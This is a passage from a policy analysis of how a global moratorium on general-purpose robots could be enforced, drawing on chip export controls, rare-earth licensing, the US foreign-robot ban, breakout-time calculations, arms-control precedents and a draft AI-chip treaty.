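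Investigators tend to discover export violations late. In August 2025 American prosecutors charged two people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia over almost three years. On 1 October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of a California server company for allegedly shipping more than $300 million of servers by the same route, with false paperwork about the final buyers. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that investigators reconstructed such cases from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards.

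Politics can add to the delay. In 2024 the US Commerce Department began investigating whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list in June 2025, according to Raj, in *Explained*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List, the government's trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026, as The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported. A week earlier, President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

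Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries instead of smuggling them. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, projects that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. In May 2026 the Commerce Department clarified that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence even if it is located elsewhere (Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026)). On 16 November, four years into the controls, the department issued a rule that extends them to data centres. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that will give Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 H100 chips provide, and to send most advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access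 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Over the same period, the US government allowed more chips to be sold to China legally. Late in 2025 it kept Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips off the Chinese market but decided to allow sales of the older H200 (Institute for Progress, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, 2025). In January 2026 the Commerce Department's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for chips of that class with case-by-case review.

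China has smuggled American chips faster than it has replaced them with its own. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes the slow replacement to controls on chipmaking equipment, which raise the cost of making chips in very large numbers, and to buggy, poorly documented software for Chinese chips. Epoch AI still expects Chinese developers to train models on domestic chips, at extra cost, when they can't get Western ones.

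Controls on chipmaking machines seem to have held better than those on chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced lithography machines. Each is about the size of a bus and needs regular service from ASML, whereas a smuggler can carry chips in a suitcase. For robots, the closest equivalent is the equipment that grinds gears and screws. Controls on it might slow a country that lacks its own machine-tool industry, but companies in several countries make grinding machines, so no one government could hold back a determined buyer as the Dutch government can with lithography.

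### China's controls on rare earths and magnets

China has used the same kind of licence against its customers. In April 2025 it began requiring case-by-case approval for exports of seven rare-earth elements and the magnets that contain them. These elements include dysprosium and terbium, which are used in heat-resistant magnets. In October 2025 China announced controls on five more elements and, for the first time, on products that foreign factories make with Chinese rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The United States had long claimed similar power over foreign chips made with American technology.

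The April controls caused shortages within weeks. Chinese magnet exports in May 2025 were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford shut a Chicago car plant for a week because it had run short of magnets. Elon Musk told investors in April 2025 that the shortage was affecting Tesla's Optimus robot and that Beijing wanted an assurance that the magnets were not for military use. Exports recovered over the summer as the ministry issued more licences. The shortage can explain only part of why Tesla missed its production target that year, because the company was still redesigning the robot. Chinese robot makers bought their magnets at home and needed no licence, which gave them an advantage over foreign rivals.

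Applicants also had to disclose details of their business. In 2025, Western companies complained that Chinese officials asked for customer lists and production details. A treaty inspector would want much the same records, but these companies were giving them to a competitor's government, which made no promise about how it would use them.

Beijing paused the October measures for a year in November 2025, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. Washington suspended a rule that extended its blacklist to companies owned by firms already on it, until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). On that day China extended its pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*). Later that month it extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, to 27 January.

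These extensions left the April 2025 licences in place, so foreign robot makers still need Beijing's approval for their best magnets. China also kept its ban on exports to American military users, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). The wider US-China trade truce also expires on 10 January. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including 20% on China, and Beijing reserved the right to respond.

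### The American ban on foreign-made robots

The United States has restricted robot imports through a July 2026 FCC ban, which rests on the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019. The law requires the FCC to add equipment to its Covered List, and so refuse to authorize it, once national security officials determine that the equipment poses an unacceptable risk. A White House group sent the FCC such a determination about foreign-made robots on 27 July, and the FCC acted the next day.

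The officials' first reason was that dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the American economy and national security. According to the FCC (2026) notice, they also argued that hostile actors could use networked robots to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". These reasons don't address how many robots the world should have.

The ban covers new humanoids, four-legged robots and many wheeled ones, including those made by allies. According to Sidley, a robot assembled in the United States counts as American only if American parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components, rising to 75% in 2029. Parts from Japan or Germany count as foreign. Actuators alone cost more than the allowed foreign share, so an American company that imports all its actuators would fail the test. The ban therefore pushes companies to build gear and motor factories in the United States as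 well as robot factories.

Models that the FCC had authorized before 28 July can stay on sale. Makers of other foreign robots can apply to the Department of War for an exemption until 1 January 2028, but they must say how many people they will hire in the United States, how much factory space they will add and how much they will invest.

China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies, and promised "all measures necessary" to defend them. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said protectionism would only hurt American companies and consumers (Chan, 2026, *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*). Chan also reported that the research firm Omdia warned the ban could interfere with joint work, such as the humanoid design built on a Unitree body that Nvidia presented in June.

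By late October, the FCC had exempted products from at least seven companies, including a Californian floor cleaner and a whole class of automated carts from the South Korean company T-Robotics, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). It also gave Intel a one-year waiver to modify foreign-made robots already in its chip factories, because Intel said it couldn't find American ones (TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*).

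Other rules have become stricter. Since 13 October the FCC has refused to authorize devices that contain certain computing parts from blacklisted companies, wherever the device is made, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). On 28 October Trump declared that imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts threaten national security. Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) explains that the proclamation imposes no tariffs yet, but orders talks with trading partners and asks for a report within 180 days, by about 26 April 2027. Tariffs, quotas or support for American factories could follow.

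Congress has considered narrower measures. In March 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer proposed barring the federal government from buying or operating Chinese ground robots, or funding their use (Virginia Business, *US lawmakers to introduce bill to ban government use of Chinese robots*, 2026). The GUARD Act would have federal agencies review Chinese humanoids and four-legged robots and restrict the riskiest.

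### Fewer robots or two supply chains

The American ban has probably lowered world production a little. Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at Morningstar, doesn't expect it to "materially slow" Chinese humanoids, because their makers have a large base at home and can export elsewhere. Shipment data are consistent with that forecast. Counterpoint counted more humanoids worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, which fell mostly after the ban, than in all of 2025. The ban could still have had an effect, because older models remained on sale and shipments might have grown faster without it.

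Suppose, as 80,000 Hours does, that each doubling of total output cuts costs by 20%. If the market splits and Chinese companies keep 90% of the output, their costs end up about 3.5% higher than in a single market. An American supply chain with the other 10% has costs about twice as high as in a single market. This calculation exaggerates the gap because it assumes that neither side learns anything from the other. Even so, the ban probably makes robots more expensive mainly for American buyers and does little to China, which makes most of them.

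Over several years the ban could raise world production. American companies that would have bought Chinese robots have a reason to build their own, and the government may pay part of the cost. According to Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026), the October proclamation's possible remedies include a programme to encourage investment in robot production. China's magnet controls have a similar effect, since every interruption in supply is another reason to build mines and magnet plants in other countries. The world would then have more capacity than a single market needed, and a later moratorium would have to close more of it.

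A second supply chain also makes it harder to enforce a halt by withholding parts. At the end of 2026, Beijing could slow American robot makers by withholding magnets, and European suppliers could slow some Chinese makers by withholding roller screws. Each side would lose that power once the other made its own parts.

### What a joint halt could reuse

Export controls have given governments tools that a moratorium would need. The most useful may be the new export-control list for robots from China, which makes most of the world's humanoids. The list specifies which humanoids China considers sensitive. American officials also have a definition, and negotiators could start by comparing the two texts.

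Licensing offices already employ people who can read a technical specification and recognise a front company. China's commerce ministry decides which foreign buyers can have China's best magnets, and the US Commerce Department does the same for advanced machine tools. Under a moratorium, these offices could refuse parts to any undeclared robot plant in any country. Customs services could exchange records of gears, screws and actuators every month, and so find a mismatch like the one between Malaysia and China within weeks. They would first have to agree on detailed product codes, because a customs entry for "gears" doesn't show whether the gears fit a robot.

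The largest change would be licensing domestic sales, which each state would need to do because export controls don't cover a Chinese gear maker's sales to a Chinese robot factory. This would come close to controlling production, and companies would resist it much more strongly than export controls because it would reduce the domestic sales that present controls protect.

Existing controls have also made such cooperation harder to propose. The United States has restricted chip exports, blacklisted Chinese companies and closed its market to Chinese robots, citing security each time. If American officials now suggested a halt that fell mostly on Chinese factories, many in Beijing would see it as another such restriction. American officials also have reason to be suspicious, because China cut magnet supplies during a tariff dispute and then restored them a few months at a time.

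Both governments could reduce that suspicion by keeping the halt out of their trade talks. The Megaspeed case and the two-month extensions suggest that each government decides how strictly to apply its controls partly by how relations are going that month. If they ran a robot treaty that way, they would overlook violations during a friendly summit and accuse each other during a tariff fight. The treaty's licensing rules should therefore have their own timetable, and a joint office should apply them, so that neither president can approve a gear shipment in exchange for a lower tariff.

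## Responding to violations before they pay off

If inspectors find a secret robot plant, other states still have to respond, and the violator can keep building while they decide how. In a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Ikle (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it fears consequences that outweigh its gains from cheating.

### Breakout time

Responding to a violation takes five steps. Someone detects a possible violation. Investigators attribute it by finding out who is responsible and ruling out innocent explanations. Other states then decide what to do, they impose a penalty, and the penalty takes effect. A moratorium deters cheating only if all five steps take less time in total than the breakout time, which runs from when a violator starts cheating until it has an advantage that others can't undo.

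If the violator's fleet doubles at a steady rate,

breakout time = D × log₂(M/S)

where S is the number of robots it starts with, M is the number that gives it a lasting advantage, and D is the robot doubling time. From 20,000 robots to a million, M/S is 50, which takes about 5.6 doublings. The breakout time is therefore 5.6 years if the fleet doubles every year and 1.4 years, or 17 months, if it doubles every three months. Three months is a pessimistic assumption, since the shortest doubling time that Binder calculates is four.

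The next table follows both fleets while other states respond. The durations are guesses, and fairly optimistic ones.

| Step | Time it takes | Months since the start | Fleet at yearly doubling | Fleet at quarterly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 6 months | 6 | 28,000 | 80,000 |
| Attribution | 3 months | 9 | 34,000 | 160,000 |
| Decision | 3 months | 12 | 40,000 | 320,000 |
| Penalty begins | 2 months | 14 | 45,000 | 508,000 |
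| Penalty takes effect | 6 months | 20 | 63,000 | 2 million |

With yearly doubling, the penalty takes effect with about four years to spare, but with quarterly doubling it comes three months too late. The result doesn't depend much on M, because a violator that needed ten million robots instead of one million would take only ten months longer at the quarterly rate.

Assuming a constant doubling time may overstate how long enforcers have to respond. Forethought's note on the industrial explosion predicts that the number of robots will double one to five times before robots become twice as easy to make, and that the growth rate will then double too. If that takes three doublings, a fleet that starts by doubling every year reaches a million robots in 4.3 years. If it takes only one, the fleet reaches a million in about two years. But Davidson and Hadshar's real examples of fast growth in physical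 goods, which are solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, doubled about every two years. At that rate, breakout would take eleven years.

### Head starts

Existing robots shorten the breakout time even if they are legal, because a government with 20,000 secret humanoids could also take over the ones in its country's shops and laboratories.

Stockpiled parts are almost as good as finished robots. If a humanoid takes 40 hours of labor to assemble and test, 16,000 workers could build 200,000 of them from stockpiled parts in about three months. A large car company employs more people than that.

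| Starting position | Time to a million at yearly doubling | Time to a million at quarterly doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 secret robots | 5.6 years | 17 months |
| The same, plus 80,000 legal robots | 3.3 years | 10 months |
| The same 20,000, plus parts for 200,000 | 2.2 years, after assembly | 7 months, after assembly |
| All of these | 1.7 years, after assembly | 5 months, after assembly |

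The formula doesn't apply to idle factories, because they add robots at a fixed rate from the day they reopen. A state that kept enough plants and suppliers to make 500,000 robots a year could go from 20,000 robots to a million in just under two years, even if no robot helped build another. The nine Chinese suppliers in Goldman Sachs's survey were planning capacity for as many as a million robots a year, which would shorten the time to about a year.

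While people still build the robots, idle capacity is a bigger danger than the doubling time. A moratorium that only halted production would leave its members a year or two from breakout. It should also require owners to dismantle the lines that make humanoid gears and screws, and limit stocks of parts to what legal producers use in a few months.

### What made the Montreal Protocol work

The strongest precedent for a worldwide production ban is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every UN member state has joined. It covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam until scientists showed that the chemicals destroy the ozone layer. The original treaty would only have halved CFC production, but its parties later agreed to end nearly all of it, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in the rest.

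Companies could give up CFCs because they had something else to sell. DuPont, the largest producer, was among the firms that developed replacements. Some of these also turned out to be harmful, and the current text of the *Montreal Protocol* (1987) controls two families of them, hydrochlorofluorocarbons and hydrofluorocarbons, in separate articles.

Countries that stayed out of the treaty lost trade with those that joined. UNEP's *Article 4*, the treaty's rules on trade, required parties to stop importing the main CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. Parties also agreed to ban imports from non-parties of listed products that contained CFCs, to discourage exports of CFC technology to them, and to give no new subsidies or credit for selling them CFC plants. A non-party could avoid the trade bans by proving that it was obeying the treaty's limits.

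Poorer countries got ten extra years and financial help. Rich countries have paid more than $4 billion into a fund that covers the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC plants over about a decade.

### How scientists caught the CFC-11 makers

By the start of 2010, governments were reporting that CFC production had ended. The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere should then have fallen faster each year, but by 2013 it was falling more slowly. NOAA (2021), a fact sheet from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, explains how scientists traced the cause. Two networks measure the gas at 13 remote sites around the world. Because scientists know roughly how long CFC-11 survives in the air, they can use these measurements to calculate how much is being emitted.

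Using wind data and measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan that catch polluted air from the Asian mainland, they traced the emissions mainly to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, so extra emissions alone did not prove that anyone was making more. But emissions of carbon tetrachloride, which factories use to make CFC-11, and of CFC-12, which they usually make alongside it, had followed a similar pattern, which suggested new production.

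The scientists announced the rise in 2018. That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, published *Blowing It* (2018), which presented evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces were using CFC-11 to make foam. Its researchers had posed as buyers, and the sellers told them that most Chinese foam makers still used the chemical because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives.

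China opened investigations and confirmed illegal production and use. The country's plastics industry association called on companies to boycott the chemical, according to EIA. The table gives NOAA's emissions estimates in thousands of tonnes a year.

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| Before the violation (2008–2012) | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| During it (from 2014 to 2017 or 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
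| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* credits the studies and investigations with prompting a Chinese crackdown, after which the decline resumed. That is probably mostly right, but NOAA dates the fall in eastern China's production to 2017–2018, so some of it may have come before the public announcement. Eastern China also accounts for only 60% (±30 percentage points) of the worldwide drop, and nobody has located the rest. According to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*, Stephen Montzka, who led the global study, said the treaty appeared to have passed a major test.

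The response to illegal CFC-11 production was slow. Emissions took about six years to return to earlier levels after the first signs of an increase. By then, the violators had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to the stock in foam and other products, which will keep leaking. The ozone layer could withstand the delay because the episode will add less than 2.5% to the chlorine in the atmosphere. A similar delay could matter more with robots, since a fleet of 20,000 that doubled every year would grow to 1.28 million in six years.

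### Which of these conditions robots meet

For now, factories can use people, fixed arms or single-purpose machines instead of general-purpose robots. CFC replacements generally improved with time, which made the ban easier to keep. A robot moratorium would become harder to keep as general-purpose robots improved and their substitutes fell behind. The CFC-11 case shows that even a modest difference in price and quality can tempt hundreds of small firms to break a ban.

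Trade restrictions would only partly work. Members could easily refuse robots and parts from non-members, but it would be harder to refuse a car or phone that humanoids had assembled in a non-member's factory, because they couldn't tell from the product who had assembled it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had the same trouble with goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 they decided that restricting imports of these goods wasn't feasible. The lack of such a restriction would matter more for robots, since most of the profit would come from what the robots made.

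Compensating robot makers for lost sales looks affordable if it starts early. At Unitree's average price of about $25,000, the 60,000 humanoids that Smart Analytics Global forecast for 2026 would bring in $1.5 billion, which governments could replace in full. At a million robots a year and the same price, full compensation would cost $25 billion a year. But most of the money would go to Chinese companies, and the US Congress might refuse to pay a rival's robot makers any amount.

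The largest difference is that the CFC-11 makers were breaking Chinese law, and cheap foam had no strategic value to Beijing. Once foreigners had told the government where to look, it had good reason to close the plants itself, so nobody needed to punish China. Governments could help enforce a robot moratorium against rogue companies in the same way. But the Montreal Protocol provides no evidence about a government that cheats on purpose, and scientists can't detect robot manufacturing by sampling the air, as they did with CFC-11.

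### North Korea and Iran

Governments have cheated on nuclear weapons agreements. In 1993 North Korea gave the three months' notice required to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. The following year it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for reactors and fuel oil. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reports that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, said sanctions played an important part in that decision.

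The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty at once, on the grounds that it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. The IAEA reported the matter to the UN Security Council a month later, and the council did nothing. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006. The council imposed broad sanctions five days later, too late to stop North Korea from developing one.

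The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a better mechanism, called snapback. Any major power in the deal could file a complaint, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China couldn't block the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

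The clause worked quickly once invoked, but the Europeans were slow to invoke it, even though Iran had openly exceeded the deal's limits since July 2019. They hesitated partly because the United States had abandoned the deal first, in 2018, which made it awkward to punish Iran for breaking it later. Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions.

The table compares these delays with the growth of a robot fleet.

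| Case | From | To | Time | What 20,000 robots would become at yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | First signs of extra emissions, 2013 | Emissions back at earlier levels, 2019 | about 6 years | 1.3 million |
| North Korea | Withdrawal, January 2003 | Broad UN sanctions, October 2006 | 3.8 years | 270,000 |
| Iran | First open breach of the deal, July 2019 | Return of UN sanctions, September 2025 | 6.2 years | 1.5 million |

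Iran is also the best recent test of force. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, before the sanctions returned, and attacked again from 28 February 2026. The second campaign killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged plants. If so, the bombing had stopped Iran's work at those plants for sixteen months, which years of diplomacy had failed to do.

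But they also ended most inspections. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reported that the Bushehr power station is the only site the agency has inspected since the June 2025 war. Iran won't discuss more inspections while the American president threatens further attacks. Kazem Gharibabadi, an Iranian deputy foreign minister, suggested that the agency's request to see the bombed sites was probably meant to show how well American weapons had worked. His suspicion is an extreme case of the trade-off between transparency and security, because an attacker learns a lot from a report on the damage.

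The attacks may still lead Iran to leave the treaty. Xinhua reported that in November 2026 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called on the authorities to consider withdrawing. Members of parliament also debated withdrawal, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

### Leaving legally, and letting a treaty lapse

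A state that wants to build robots can withdraw from a moratorium instead of cheating, if the treaty allows it. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would withdraw from the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans the production, storage and use of anti-personnel mines. They feared Russia, which never joined the convention and has laid mines across Ukraine. Several of the five are among the most law-abiding countries in the world. They all gave the six months' notice that the convention requires, and nobody penalised them. South Korea and Japan might well leave a robot moratorium in the same way if China stayed out of it.

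New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia also offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did too, but says it got no answer, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. The Trump administration wants China in any new agreement.

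In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) offers two explanations for this lack of interest. Leaders have seen nothing as frightening as the Cuban Missile Crisis, so they don't think the lack of a treaty does them much harm. Each side also fears that if it looks eager, the other will demand concessions on something else, such as Ukraine. Both would apply to renewing a robot moratorium, particularly if it had worked so well that nobody had seen the danger it was meant to prevent.

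A moratorium's rules on leaving should depend on the breakout time. Three months' notice is too short if a fleet can double in that time. A year would be safer, with inspections and the production ban continuing until the year is up. A government could ignore the rule, as North Korea in effect did, but doing so would clearly warn its rivals. A fixed end date would also give every member reason to prepare its factories as the date approaches. Raising the permitted output in steps over several years would reduce the advantage of being ready on the first day.

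### Penalties for a major power

China would be the hardest state to punish, because it makes most of the world's robots and many of the parts its rivals need. The United States would be almost as hard to punish, because it dominates finance and AI chips.

Tariffs hurt both sides, so very high ones are hard to keep up for the months a penalty would need. In April 2025 the United States raised its new tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and China replied with high tariffs and export licences for magnets. By mid-May both governments had cut the tariffs steeply. The United States has also already used its robot import ban and chip controls, so it can't threaten China with them for breaking a moratorium.

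An embargo on European roller screws and Nvidia chips would be better targeted, but a violator that planned ahead would have stockpiled both. China could also retaliate by cutting off magnet exports. Even Iran, under an American blockade, has found a way to retaliate. The speaker of its parliament said that if Iran can't export oil from the Gulf, nobody else will, according to Global Times' *Iran to take action if US refrains from ending blockade, accepting conditions* (2026).

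Sabotage can delay a violator. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them within months. Robots may be easier targets, since many take software updates over a network. But a violator could keep its secret fleet offline, and sabotage that nobody admits to does little to warn other governments.

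Using military force against China or the United States would risk nuclear war. No government is likely to take that risk over a stockpile of humanoid robots, so threatening force would not deter either country.

These penalties all work better when many countries join in, but often few do. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's. Chinese cheating on a robot moratorium might likewise worry China's neighbours but not Brazil. Roberts also found that many American allies had stopped trusting American evidence after Washington could not substantiate its accusations in the 1980s about Soviet chemical weapons. He added that some of them may have found it more convenient to argue about evidence than to impose penalties. An international inspectorate would help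 with the distrust but not with the reluctance to impose penalties. China and the United States can also each veto any penalties proposed in the Security Council.

### Matching the violator's production

States that had kept the moratorium could respond to a violation by starting to build robots themselves. They could do so without a Security Council vote or a coalition, and they would end up with useful machines. This makes a threat to build robots more credible than a threat of an embargo, which hurts the economy of the state that imposes it.

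Ikle doubted that this kind of response would deter much. In his 1961 article, which Roberts summarises, he distinguished "restorative" measures, which bring back the military situation that existed before the treaty, from punitive ones that leave the violator worse off. If the others only restore the old situation, a violator thinks "heads you lose, tails we're even". Suppose it gains G when nobody catches it and detection has a probability p. With a purely restorative response, cheating is worth (1 − p)G on average, which is above zero unless detection is certain. To remove the temptation, the others have to impose a loss L such that

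pL > (1 − p)G

At a 75% chance of detection, the loss has to exceed a third of the gain, and at 50% it has to exceed the whole gain.

Matching production can impose such a loss if both governments dislike a robot race. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each side got 0 when both held back, −2 when both built, and 3 when it built alone. If those are yearly results over a ten-year moratorium, and the violator builds alone for t years before its rival matches it, the violator's total is

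3t − 2(10 − t)

This is negative if t is less than four years. Cheating is therefore a mistake if a rival starts within four years, unless the violator has already gained a lead that nobody can undo.

A country that starts building robots after a violator does won't catch up by building at the same rate. If both fleets start at the same size and double at the same rate, a one-year delay leaves the violator with twice as many robots at yearly doubling and sixteen times as many at quarterly doubling, and the ratio never shrinks. Navies faced a similar delay before the Second World War. The London Naval Treaty of 1936 let its members build bigger battleships if an outsider did. In 1938 the United States, Britain and France used that clause to raise the limit to 45,000 tons, because Japan would not deny that it was building larger ships. Japan's *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, and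 the first American battleship built to the new limit followed fourteen months later.

To match a violator quickly, other states need factories or parts in reserve, but a state could use the same reserves to break out. As a compromise, each large state could keep parts for 100,000 robots in a few stores sealed by the inspectorate. If anyone opened a store, the inspectorate would know within days. The violator in the first table has 40,000 robots after a year of yearly doubling, which the reserve would be more than enough to match. But the reserve would fall far short of the 320,000 robots the violator has after a year of quarterly doubling. The treaty could also free the other members from their limits automatically once the inspectorate confirmed a large violation, which would remove the slowest step in the Iranian case.

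Threatening to match a violation would not deter a government that expected to win the resulting race. At the end of 2026, Beijing has good reason to expect that it would win. Unitree alone plans slightly more yearly capacity than Goldman Sachs forecasts for all of South Korea's supply chains in 2030. The United States, South Korea, Japan and Germany would have to pool their gears, motors and factories for the threat to work against China. Beijing would also know that governments that feared losing control of AI systems would be reluctant to start a race, because it would create the large robot population that the moratorium was supposed to prevent.

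## Limiting AI chips, software or robot capabilities instead

A halt to robot production would be hard to enforce against China and the United States, so governments could instead limit AI chips, what each robot can do, or the number of robots that factories may build.

### Robots and AI chips compared

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed draft treaty on AI chips. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers think superintelligent AI could kill everyone if companies build it with today's methods. Most of the chip column below relies on the paper's description of how companies make the chips.

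| | AI chips | General-purpose robots |
|---|---|---|
| Number of makers | Nvidia designs most of them; TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors | Over 150 humanoid firms in China alone, though five firms ship 85% of the world's humanoids |
| Choke points | ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines; two or three companies dominate fast memory | Strain-wave gears and roller screws, probably until about 2030 |
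| Visibility of plants | A few very large chip factories; the biggest data centres stand out by their size and power use | Assembly fits into an ordinary car-parts plant |
| Civilian uses | Many, including chatbots, research and self-driving cars | Mostly entertainment, research and data collection so far |
| Ease of conversion | The same chips can run an old model or train a new one; few other factories could start making them | New software gives a robot a new job; car and electronics plants could assemble robots if they had the parts |
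| Speed of copying | A new chip factory takes years, but a trained model can spread to many chips within hours | AGIBOT doubled its total output in about three months; robots that built robots might double in a year or less |

Chips look easier to count than robots because a government could track nearly the whole supply by watching a handful of sites. They are also easier to find in use because they need a lot of electricity. Ten thousand H100s, the Nvidia chips that analysts use as a unit of computing power, draw about 14 megawatts with their cooling. In less than six hours, they use as much electricity as testing 10,000 humanoids would. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre of that size. They are unsure about one with 1,000 chips, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find.

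Robots are easier to count than AI chips in one respect, because so few exist. Nvidia shipped about 3.8 million data-centre chips in 2023, while Counterpoint counted roughly 54,000 humanoids across 2025 and the first nine months of 2026. A chip treaty would have to track down chips that companies have already sold. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, a little more than Unitree's average humanoid, but it is much smaller and easier to hide.

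The advantage of limiting chips is shrinking as developers learn to do more with fewer of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 chips in 2025 would take about 120 in 2029, few enough to be hard to find. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the network design behind modern chatbots, cut the required computing by a factor of about seven. Developers can also get better answers from a trained model by letting it compute for longer. Meanwhile, China is building its own chip supply chain, and smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of chips past American export controls.

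A limit on robots should weaken more slowly. Better software could double the output of a humanoid that works at half a person's speed, but the robot's motors, battery and two hands still limit what it can do. If a self-sufficient AI population would need millions of robots with today's software, better software is unlikely to reduce that to thousands.

### The MIRI team's draft agreement

The draft would stop the development of superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which the team thinks could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states. At first they would be the only members of its executive council, and each would have a veto.

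The main limits apply to training, in which computers adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. The draft measures the size of a training run in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
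| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Retraining a model older than the agreement, above 10²³ operations | Banned |

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. A cap at that level would stop companies from training models as large as these, though people could keep using the existing ones. The team would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already proposed a ban above 10²⁴ operations and regulation above 10²¹, with yearly reviews because better algorithms would allow more capable models within the same limits.

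The coalition would enforce these limits by gathering chips where inspectors can watch them. Within 120 days, each state would have to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared data centre. It would also hand over a register of these chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Broken chips would still count until inspectors certified their destruction. Companies could keep ownership of their chips and use them remotely. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

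The 16-chip limit follows from the training thresholds. Sixteen H100s working at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They reach 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴, so a banned run would be very slow for anyone who stayed under the limit. But three years of algorithmic progress at the usual rate would cut an equivalent run from two years to 27 days.

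For this reason the draft also restricts research. States would ban or monitor work on better general training methods, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips. To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The team estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

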